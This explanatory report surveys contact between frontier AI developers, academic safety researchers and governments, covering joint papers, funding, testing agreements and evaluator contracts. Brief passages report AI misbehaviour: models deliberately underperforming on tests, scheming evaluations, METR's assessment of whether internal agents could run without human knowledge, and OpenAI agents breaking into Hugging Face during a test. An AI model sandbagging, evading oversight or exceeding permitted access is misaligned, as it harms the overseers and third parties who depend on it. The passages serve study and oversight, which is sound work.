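# Contact between frontier AI developers, academic researchers and governments: channels, frequency, frictions and measurement

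## The three groups, the kinds of contact and the records they leave

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable. Academic safety researchers work at universities and study how AI systems fail or cause harm. Governments may regulate, test or buy the developers' models. The three groups meet, write papers together, fund one another's work, share unreleased models and hire one another's staff. A good deal of this contact leaves no public record.

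### Who takes part

Each group has divisions that matter when counting contacts. Inside a developer, research teams build and train models, safety teams look for dangerous abilities and failures, and policy teams answer government consultations, brief officials and lobby. A professor can write papers with a developer's safety team for years without meeting anyone from its policy team.

University researchers teach, publish and compete for grants. Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous behaviour, often by arrangement with the developer. They do similar work to some academics, but they publish much of it in reports on their own websites, so journal searches miss it.

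In government, legislatures pass laws, ministries draft policy and spend money, regulators enforce rules, and testing institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examine models. A testing institute may lack the power to compel developers to cooperate. CAISI, for example, tests models under voluntary agreements and still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

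Each group has something the others cannot easily get elsewhere. Developers have the models, the computing power to run them and knowledge of how they were trained. CAISI reports that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which ordinary customers do not get. Researchers bring expertise that does not depend on a model's sales. Governments have legal authority, public money and secrets, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments. Researchers who accept a company's money or access gain the means to study its models, but may lose some of the independence that makes their research valuable.

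### Channels, ties and influence

A channel is a repeatable way in which two groups exchange information, access, money or people, such as a joint paper or a ministerial meeting. A tie is one observed link between two people or organisations through a channel. A paper with one author at a university and one at a developer links a single pair of people, while a report with 30 authors links 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, many of whom may never have communicated. Counting links between organisations instead might give only a few ties for the same report.

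Four properties of contact are easy to confuse. Contact exists if there is at least one tie. Its frequency is the number of ties in a given period. Its direction is who gives and who receives, which can differ depending on what is being transferred. For example, a company may send money to a university while the university sends findings to the company. Contact has influence if one party did something it would not have done without the other.

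Author lists and meeting registers are good evidence that contact took place and fair evidence of how often, and they occasionally show its direction. They rarely establish whether the contact influenced policy, because nobody can observe what a government would have chosen without the meeting. Siar (2023), in *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence*, attributes this difficulty to the number of people and institutions that shape any policy, which leaves evaluators without an acceptable comparison case.

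A record of frequent contact does not show that the contact had any influence. Suppose a ministry's AI unit talks to the same professor every week for six months while it drafts a rule, but the minister settled the content before the first call and the draft never changes. The unit's diary would show about 26 contacts, though the professor had no influence on the rule. Even if the rule matched the professor's advice, the match would not show influence. LIAISE's *The Science-policy Interface* (2011), a review by a European research network, notes that research seems to affect decisions directly only in a minority of cases, especially when it supports what officials already planned. Officials may also keep researchers close for their own reasons. Siar describes a "tactical" use of research, in which policymakers cite it to delay action or deflect blame.

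Research findings also take time to have an effect. Siar cites an estimate that they take 17 years on average to reach policy and practice. AI policy may well move faster, but the first government institutes for testing frontier models date only from 2023, so a researcher who finds no visible influence yet has learned little.

### Concepts from science-policy studies

Scholars of environmental and health policy met most of these problems long before frontier models existed, and several of their terms are useful here. The broadest is the science-policy interface, which Sybille van den Hove defined in 2007 as the social processes through which scientists and other actors in policy exchange knowledge and build it together to enrich decisions. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013), which van den Hove co-wrote, added enriching research to that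 aim. Its definition covers everything from large formal institutions to conversations between two people.

The definition fits AI, but many of the scientists who know most about frontier models work for the companies that a law would apply to. When they brief a minister, they do so both as experts and as people with a stake in the law.

On this account, an interface works when people find its knowledge credible, relevant to their needs and fairly produced. These qualities can conflict. Sarkki and colleagues identified four tensions from two workshops and eight interviews with people experienced in biodiversity policy. One is personal, because a scientist who spends hours advising officials has less time for peer-reviewed papers. Another is between speed and quality, since an answer that arrives in time for a decision may not have been thoroughly reviewed. That tension is probably worse in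 AI, where a model can be out of date before a journal publishes a paper about it.

A boundary organisation works between science and government and answers to both. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three criteria. The organisation helps to create things that both sides can use for their own ends, such as a patent, which establishes a scientist's priority and lets a politician measure what research produces. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who often mediate. It also has a separate line of accountability to each side. One of their possible examples is the Health Effects Institute, which supports and reviews research on air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. Answering to two sides can make an organisation more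 stable, but doesn't guarantee its survival. The US Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, mainly as a gesture of fiscal discipline, although the office had a reputation for political neutrality.

CAISI only partly meets this definition. It is the main point of contact between industry and the US government, but it works under the direction of the commerce secretary and has no matching duty to the research community. Who such bodies answer to can also change without a change in the law. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

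Individuals can do similar work as knowledge brokers, which *Knowledge Brokers at the Science Policy Interface* (Bortolus et al., 2025) describes as intermediaries between parties who otherwise lack a connection. *Knowledge brokering* (Ward, House and Hamer, 2009) distinguishes brokers who manage knowledge, brokers who link the people who produce it with the people who use it, and brokers who train users to find it themselves. In *What policymakers want*, an interview study about policy briefs on animal disease, 7 of 14 interviewees saw value in a dedicated broker, while 2 feared that the role might compromise other scientists' independence.

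Roger Pielke sorts experts into four roles by what they are trying to do, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an essay introducing the framework of his book *The Honest Broker*. The pure scientist stays out of politics. The science arbiter answers factual questions from a decision-maker. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome. The honest broker clarifies or widens the options and leaves the choice to others. A professor who urges a parliament to pass a particular AI bill is an issue advocate, while one who explains the likely effects of three rival bills is closer to an honest broker.

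Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as a scientific finding. Pielke (2007) warned in the closing chapter that advocacy often takes this form. Some critics doubt that honest brokers exist at all. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Society for Social Studies of Science) draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom to argue that all analysis serves some constituency, and that experts should admit their leanings while still helping to solve shared problems. Pielke concedes part of this, saying that one person can rarely act as an honest broker in a heated dispute and that a committee has a better chance.

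Regulatory capture is the most serious charge against close contact. It means that the regulated industry's influence led to a policy outcome against the public interest. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) count a shift in policy away from the public interest as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and the industry intended it. Someone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

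Contact alone does not prove regulatory capture. US financial regulators missed investment fraud and toxic loans while their staff moved back and forth between Washington and Wall Street. Carpenter and Moss call capture plausible in that case, and add that "plausibility, however, lies quite a distance from proof." Even a frank private letter may not be enough. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to make use of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator, and predicted that it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it contains only Olney's prediction, with no evidence of what the commission later did.

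Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases of capture, which they treat as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, but under strong capture the public would do better with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency.

### The trouble with "closing the gap"

Many writers blame poor policy on officials' failure to use what researchers know, and propose better communication as the remedy. Reichmann and Wieser (2022), in *Open science at the science–policy interface*, reviewed writing of this kind, much of it about health, and concluded that most of it rests on a linear model, in which knowledge passes from scientists to policymakers and improves decisions when it arrives.

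The political scientist Robert Hoppe, whose criticisms LIAISE summarises, objects that influence runs both ways. Officials steer research through the questions they ask; a ministry that pays for tests of hacking ability will get more research on hacking. Scientists help decide what counts as a problem, as well as supplying ways to solve it. Politicians can also present a strategy in scientific language. Siar, following the scholars Christina Boswell and Katherine Smith, lists four possible relations: research shapes policy, politics shapes research, the two produce each other, or they run as separate systems. A researcher who assumes the first will interpret every joint meeting as scientists giving evidence to officials, including meetings where the ministry was telling scientists what to study.

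The objection has limits, because the studies that Reichmann and Wieser reviewed report that personal relationships are a major aid to the use of evidence, and their search left out fields that take the influence of research for granted. So contact may well help. But they point out that nobody has tested the assumption that using more evidence leads to better outcomes. Contact with companies raises a further problem, because steps that bring officials closer to expertise can also bring them closer to the firms that employ the experts. More meetings could make officials better informed or more open to capture by those firms, and counting the meetings will not show which.

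### Contact from 2023 to 2026

Contact has grown quickly, most visibly in government testing. The United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the American institute by 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five (Tom's Hardware). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These events mostly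 concern government testing in the United States, and they don't show whether professors or ministers had more contact with developers over the same years.

### Channels and their records

Even a prominent channel can leave few public records. In September 2026 the White House had still not released its August testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Informal contact is even harder to trace. Reichmann and Wieser found that policymakers trust their personal contacts most for information, that academics are rarely among those contacts, and that these exchanges lack transparency. The gaps in the last column below are therefore as important as the records beside them.

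| Channel | Parties | What passes | Public record | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | Developers, universities | Ideas, data, credit | Authors' names and affiliations | Who did which work; projects that produced no paper |
| Research funding | Developers, universities, governments | Money, research questions | Grant announcements, acknowledgements in papers | Full amounts, conditions, rejected applications |
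| Access to models | Developers, academics, non-profit evaluators | Models, computing credits, test results | Programme pages, published evaluations | Refusals, contract terms, findings that only the company sees |
| Government testing | Developers, testing institutes | Unreleased models, test results | Announced agreements, some evaluation reports | Unpublished results and rules; changes a developer made in response |
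| Meetings and lobbying | Developers, academics, ministers, legislators, officials | Information, requests, arguments | Meeting registers, lobbying filings | Calls and messages; what people said |
| Expert reports, panels and dialogues | All three groups | Reviews of evidence, advice | Reports, lists of authors and members | Disputes over drafts; who persuaded whom |
| Public comments | Developers and researchers, to governments | Positions on proposed rules | Published responses | Whether officials read or used them |
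| Policy citations | Researchers, governments, think tanks | Research findings | Reference lists in policy documents | Use without citation; the reason for citing |
| Staff moves | All three groups | Skills, contacts, inside knowledge | Career profiles, announcements | Reasons for moving; private advice to former colleagues |
| Public warnings by staff | Current and former employees, governments, the public | Criticism, inside information | Open letters, testimony, court filings | Confidential complaints; people who kept quiet |

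## Joint papers and research funding between companies and universities

Joint papers are the easiest form of contact between companies and universities to count, because each one lists names, employers and a date. The contact usually starts much earlier, with a placement, a grant or access to something only the company has.

### How joint work starts

Google and its DeepMind unit place student researchers on their teams for several months at a time, though they don't always label the work as safety research, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Anthropic runs a four-month safety fellowship. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with a mentor. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows later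 joined the company full time. Applicants don't need a doctorate, so some of these papers may not link Anthropic to any university.

OpenAI started a similar pilot in September 2026. It offers fellows a stipend, computing support and mentors, and expects a paper, benchmark or dataset by February 2027, but gives them no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, according to an Anthropic recruitment page. A researcher can therefore work with a developer's staff for months without using an unreleased model.

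Dual appointments, in which a professor also works part-time for a company, are harder to count. A professor with two such posts can list both affiliations on a solo paper, and a method that looks only at affiliations will record it as a collaboration.

Companies give some money directly to researchers. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), OpenAI offered $5 million for outside studies, with up to $1 million per project. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's safety framework, which lists research awards and joint centres with the University of Southern California and MIT.

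Other money passes through shared funds such as UK AISI's Alignment Project, which pools contributions from governments, charities and companies. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and reports more than 800 applications for the first 60 grants. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced those grants on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the shortlisted proposals, so a professor with one of these grants may never have dealt with OpenAI.

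The AI Safety Fund puts companies closer to the researchers they fund. It began in late 2023 and has raised over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which support the fund alongside several charities. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The forum has managed it directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

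Companies also give researchers free computing. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 of credits, valid for 12 months and only for publicly available models. Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 of computing a month, or some $60,000 over a fellowship. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* describes a much broader OpenAI scheme that offers 100,000 academics free access. The scheme is part of a $250 million programme to support outside science through 2027, much of which is unrelated to AI safety. Counting all the recipients as OpenAI's academic contacts would obscure the few hundred people who work closely with its staff.

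Access to developers' data can matter more than funding, because only developers hold the usage logs, internal incident reports and fine-tuning data for their models. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that this makes independent checks of safety claims nearly impossible. They add that academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require company approval before publication.

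### What each side gains

Universities' need for money has grown. Harvard's research costs about $1.5 billion a year, of which federal agencies used to pay roughly $700 million. New federal research funding has fallen by about 20% since the Trump administration took office, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Government Funding Dropped, Harvard Found Partners*, and the university is expanding its ties with companies.

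Companies gain recruits and sometimes methods they can use. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls that work a key component of the safeguards it later deployed.

*Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project by Chow and Poon at the University of Hong Kong, compared 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. After adjustment, a joint paper had a 15.4% chance of being among the most-cited tenth for its year, compared with 9.4% for a purely academic paper and 19.3% for a company paper. Academic papers did better on a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the sources it built on. They had a 10.3% chance of reaching the top tenth, compared with 7.8% for each of the other two groups. These associations don't show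 that a professor would gain citations by adding a company co-author, because companies may choose partners and topics that would have attracted attention anyway.

### Terms on publication and confidentiality

Universities generally let a sponsor delay a paper but not stop it. Harvard University gives sponsors a limited review period, with a possible 30-day extension, before publication. There, sponsors may comment but may not unilaterally demand changes. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy bars sponsor vetoes and caps the total delay at 90 days. The University of Utah's *Policies & Compliance* page sets a similar limit and requires that researchers be free to publish without a sponsor's prior approval.

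The delay gives a sponsor time to protect patents and remove its confidential information. Companies can have a fair reason to remove information. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, notes that results may derive from confidential material the company supplied. UIDP also says that a contract should provide for joint publication if both teams will do the research.

These policies seem to conflict with the company approval that Strauss and colleagues describe. One possible explanation is that the policies govern research contracts that the university signs. A student on an internship normally works under the company's terms, and an employee who co-writes a paper may need the employer's clearance whatever the professor's contract allows.

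Grant-funded research can also go unpublished. OpenAI's teen programme requires researchers to send the company an interim update and a final report. It strongly encourages publication but does not require it. The company may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. Its scoring criteria include how well a proposal complements its internal research and whether the study can produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI providers or not.

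### How common joint papers are

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) contains the largest recent count of joint papers. It covers 127,065 papers from 2021 to 2025 in the artificial intelligence category (cs.AI) of arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post work before peer review. The researchers looked up each paper's institutions in OpenAlex, an open database of research, or in the web version of the paper if OpenAlex didn't list them. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each paper academic, industry, mixed (at least one institution of each kind) or unknown. When the model could identify no institution, the researchers used the domains of the authors' email addresses. This second pass raised accuracy from 87% to 93% on 100 papers they checked by hand.

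Many papers still had no label, so the researchers inspected 50 of them from each year, found that between 12% and 30% were mixed, and assigned labels to the rest in the same proportions. The percentages below are based on their counts.

| Year | Papers | Mixed, as first labelled | Unknown | Mixed, after reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 20% | 32% | 27% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 22% | 30% | 27% |
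| 2023 | 21,847 | 21% | 28% | 25% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 19% | 29% | 25% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 17% | 37% | 28% |

The two mixed columns move in opposite directions in 2025, but both changes are weak evidence of a trend. The first column is too low because the data for December 2025 were incomplete, with only 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000. The second depends on a sample of 50 papers, 15 of which were mixed. The sampling error on that proportion is about 13 percentage points either way, which could move the corrected share for 2025 by nearly 5 points. The number of joint papers has multiplied along with AI papers in general, but their share has stayed roughly level.

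### The Normalized Collaboration Index

A raw share has a flaw, because a paper with ten authors is likelier to include someone from a company than a paper with two. Maganur and Kejriwal therefore compare the observed share of mixed papers with the share they would expect if authors teamed up at random:

NCI = observed share of mixed papers / expected share of mixed papers

To get the expected share, let *a* be the proportion of all authors who are academic and *c* the proportion who work in industry. A random team of *k* people is entirely academic with probability *a*ᵏ and entirely industrial with probability *c*ᵏ. Any other team is mixed, so:

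Chance of a mixed paper = 1 − *a*ᵏ − *c*ᵏ

The published formula also has a term for authors whose type is unknown, but it drops out because the researchers calculate *a* and *c* so that they add up to 1. The researchers work out this chance for every paper in a month and average the results.

Their tables imply that about 72% of authors are academic and 28% industrial, assuming, as they do, that each mixed paper's authors are split evenly between the two. If five authors were chosen at random, the chance of a mixed team would be 1 − 0.72⁵ − 0.28⁵, or 1 − 0.193 − 0.002, which is about 0.80. If 20% of five-author papers are mixed, the NCI is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

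The real monthly values are close to that. The observed share of mixed papers was typically between 15% and 25%, and the NCI ran from about 0.23 to 0.37, with no sustained rise. Reassigning the unknown papers raised the NCI to between 0.33 and 0.47. Of the three subfields the researchers examined, only human-computer interaction trended upward, and it started from the lowest level, with a median of 0.21.

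Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that the boom in generative AI may be reinforcing a divide between universities and companies, and suggest the cost of computing as a likely cause. The index can't support that conclusion, because its baseline is what would happen if researchers chose co-authors regardless of where they worked. Most researchers write with people at their own institution, and nearly all of a professor's students are at the same university as the professor. We should therefore expect a value below 1 in AI or any other field with two kinds of employer.

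This alone can lower the NCI substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all papers come from a single organisation and the other half from pairs of organisations that chose each other without regard to sector. If 72% of organisations are universities, a random pair is mixed with probability 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.40. Only half the papers involve a pair, so 20% of all papers are mixed. For teams of five, the NCI is again 0.25, although nobody in this example avoids the other sector. A better baseline would come from shuffling whole organisations or research groups, or from comparing AI with fields such as chemistry.

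The index is more useful for comparing one month or subfield with another, since the flaw affects all of them, though not necessarily equally. It also covers much more than contact with frontier developers, because it counts any company as industry. The researchers' example of a mixed paper pairs Arizona State University with IBM. Their email rules classify government and military addresses as academic and ".ai" addresses as industrial, so a government testing institute could be counted as a university and a non-profit evaluator as a company.

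Conference counts show a less steady trend. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, took affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. They found 1,919 joint papers, about 9% of the total, and the share peaked around 2020 and 2021 before falling. Eight of the ten most active academic institutions were Chinese, and the two most active corporate institutions were Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024. They report that industry collaboration shrank in machine learning, while research on the web and information retrieval remained strongly industry-driven. A figure for AI as a whole is therefore a poor guide to a particular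 subfield, and an even poorer one to a few companies in San Francisco and London.

### Joint work on safety

Strauss and colleagues' sample comes closest to the groups this report covers. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). With help from a language model, they classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations.

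On that basis, the companies produced fewer generative AI papers than the universities (1,527 against 3,578) but collected more citations (119,845 against 78,858). In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Company work concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias came mostly from academics. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation and persuasion.

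The finding most relevant to contact is in a footnote, where the researchers mention "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups but give no number. They assign each author a single institution, which hides dual appointments. A developer's joint paper with Oxford or Toronto would not count as a link between the groups, because neither is among the six universities. The footnote suggests that few joint papers connect these companies to those six, but it covers generative AI research in general rather than the 1,178 safety papers.

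Calculating a proper rate requires deciding who counts as a safety researcher, and that choice could change the result a good deal. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined the split between what they call the safety community, which studies loss of control and robustness, and the ethics community, which studies fairness and present harms. Strauss and colleagues put both kinds of work under safety and reliability. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442, of which 45% were purely safety, 46% purely ethics and under 10% mixed.

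They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers. In this network, 83.1% of links joined authors in the same category. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities.

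With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors still sat on 52.9% of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people are connected to many others, rather than from a rift between safety and ethics. There is a divide, but 51% of the authors had work that matched keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by topic, not employer, so their study can't show how often academics work with developers. Their method could show this if someone relabeled the same authors as university or company staff. Shuffling those labels would provide a fairer comparison than the NCI's random teams, because each person would keep their actual co-authors.

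### Papers that acknowledge company money

Companies can fund a paper without co-authoring it. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the Scopus database to search for company funding in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They compiled a list of 3,136 corporate funders, partly by hand and partly by matching names. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. It averaged 10% between 2018 and 2022, compared with 51% for papers with public or non-profit funding.

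The company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. The study's headline result is that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. This is weaker evidence than the medians, because the percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. (An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each.) An h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this ratio favours the smallest group, which here is the company-funded one. The claim that company-funded work is insular also needs qualifying. Company-funded papers favoured other company-funded work by about 2 percentage points, but the other two groups favoured work from their own group even more.

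Gnewuch and Ruas treat their funding figures as a lower bound because authors forget or omit acknowledgements. Free models or computing may also never appear as funding. Scopus did not include papers from NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and the data end in 2022, before most of the safety fellowships and funds existed.

### What joint authorship misses

The best estimate of how many ties between companies and academics go unseen comes from research on social media, where academics depend on some of the same companies for data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 8% had an author employed by industry, but 49% had at least one author who had recently been funded by, worked for or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google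 or Microsoft. Counting joint papers would therefore have identified about a sixth of the papers with such ties. Including every tie disclosed in the papers raised the share with a visible link to 20%.

Even the 49% is probably too low. For journal editors, the researchers could compare CVs with public funding records, which showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) found that some authors disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests, and suggests that many researchers consider such ties irrelevant to their work. These figures do not measure whether the ties bias the research.

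The proportions may not hold for AI safety, where academics can do a lot with open models and don't always need a company's data. But the same method would work, because CVs list fellowships, consulting and gifts that never led to a paper. A few dozen CVs would show roughly how many ties the author lists leave out. In the social media study, the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. If AI safety is similar, a survey of typical academics would find little contact with companies, while the few professors whom ministers and journalists call first might have a great deal.

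## Access to models for researchers outside the companies

Most researchers who test a frontier model don't need to contact the company that built it. They can open an account, pay for what they use and follow the same rules as other customers. A few organisations get unreleased models, internal records and interviews with staff, usually on terms that give the company some control over what those organisations publish.

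### Levels of access

| Level | Who can get it | Main terms | What a researcher can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface, such as a chat app | Anyone in a supported country | Usage policy | What ordinary users see |
| Paid programming interface | Anyone with a developer account | Usage policy, charges for use | Behaviour and error rates over thousands of prompts |
| Researcher credits | Applicants the company selects | Usage policy, public models only | The same questions at lower cost |
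| Models with reduced safeguards | Selected testers | Confidentiality agreement, security controls, company review of publications | What a model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| Internal records | A few evaluators | Negotiated scope, redactions by the company | How a company uses and monitors its models, and what happened in an incident |
| Staff interviews | A few evaluators, alongside records | Same as for records | How staff selected the data, and what the records leave out |

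A programming interface lets a researcher's software send prompts directly to a model, so one person can run a very large experiment. The results may not hold for the developer's own chat app. Strauss and colleagues point out that the app's safeguards may be absent when another company's software calls the same model.

Researcher credits only make this work cheaper, whereas models with reduced safeguards allow tests that public models don't. When a public model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a tester can't tell whether it could have answered. The tester can find out with a "helpful-only" model, which a company trains to answer any request, even a harmful one. Some testers also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), reading it can expose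 a model that deliberately underperforms on a test.

Other questions require a company's records. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make the operation highly robust against the companies' defences. Testing public models alone could not have answered this question, because the answer depends heavily on how each company monitors its agents.

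### Programmes for individual researchers

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a programme that offers $1,000 of credits for safety and alignment research the company considers a high priority. Staff receive thousands of applications a month and review them on the first Monday. They don't reply to unsuccessful applicants and can reject anyone without giving a reason. The page doesn't give the number of awards, so it is hard to tell how selective the programme is. Recipients get only the standard models. Anthropic reserves unreleased ones for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Separately, it lets researchers request some retired models at normal prices, which helps them repeat old experiments.

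OpenAI's credits cover a wider range of topics, including fairness and the effects of AI on society. OpenAI reviews applications once every three months, and a grant can take another four weeks to arrive. A researcher who just misses a round could therefore wait about four months, by which time the company may have released a newer model.

OpenAI has also invited individual safety researchers to try models before release. Under its *Early access for safety testing*, they could design new tests or build controlled demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. The company's free ChatGPT scheme for academics gives them a research tool rather than a closer look at how the model works. It was due to start with 10,000 people, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Offers 100,000 Researchers Free ChatGPT Access*.

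Google took part in METR's risk exercise. METR lists Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as past partners in trial risk assessments.

### Contracts with non-profit evaluators

OpenAI uses outside assessors in three ways. Some run their own tests. According to a company submission in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, METR tested OpenAI's o1 model for autonomy and the ability to do AI research, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Others review OpenAI's methods. Subject experts try out a model and judge how much it helps, for example with biological tasks.

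There is unusually good evidence that an outside review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss influenced the company. Before releasing these models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to estimate how much harm someone else could do by modifying them. Outside assessors spent several weeks examining this work. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR published a summary of its advice and OpenAI's follow-up.

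OpenAI's assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company has published excerpts from some of its contracts. Assessors may use their findings in non-commercial research, but only if OpenAI first approves the publication in writing. OpenAI also treats the outputs of any model it has not released by the proposed publication date as confidential. An assessor who found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI then shelved would therefore need the company's permission to tell anyone. The contract terms are confidential too, which makes it difficult for outsiders to compare evaluators' deals.

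OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and both METR and Apollo have published reports after such a review. But this clause gives the company a power that the University of Oregon, for example, does not allow its research sponsors.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or credits, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. METR, which relies on donations, takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the models.

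For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR negotiated more freedom to publish. The four companies could redact their own non-public information, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole and saw a draft only a week before the planned publication date. METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so the public list of participants may omit a company that withdrew.

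METR says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Still, these terms are much firmer than those of its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces a statement in which METR called those tests informal and said it had no formal access commitments.

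Secrecy also makes contact harder to count. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, researchers refer to unreleased models by codename, and only those directly involved know which developer they are working with, so a survey of METR's staff could miss some of its closest ties with companies.

### Six days inside OpenAI

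In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their access in unusual detail.

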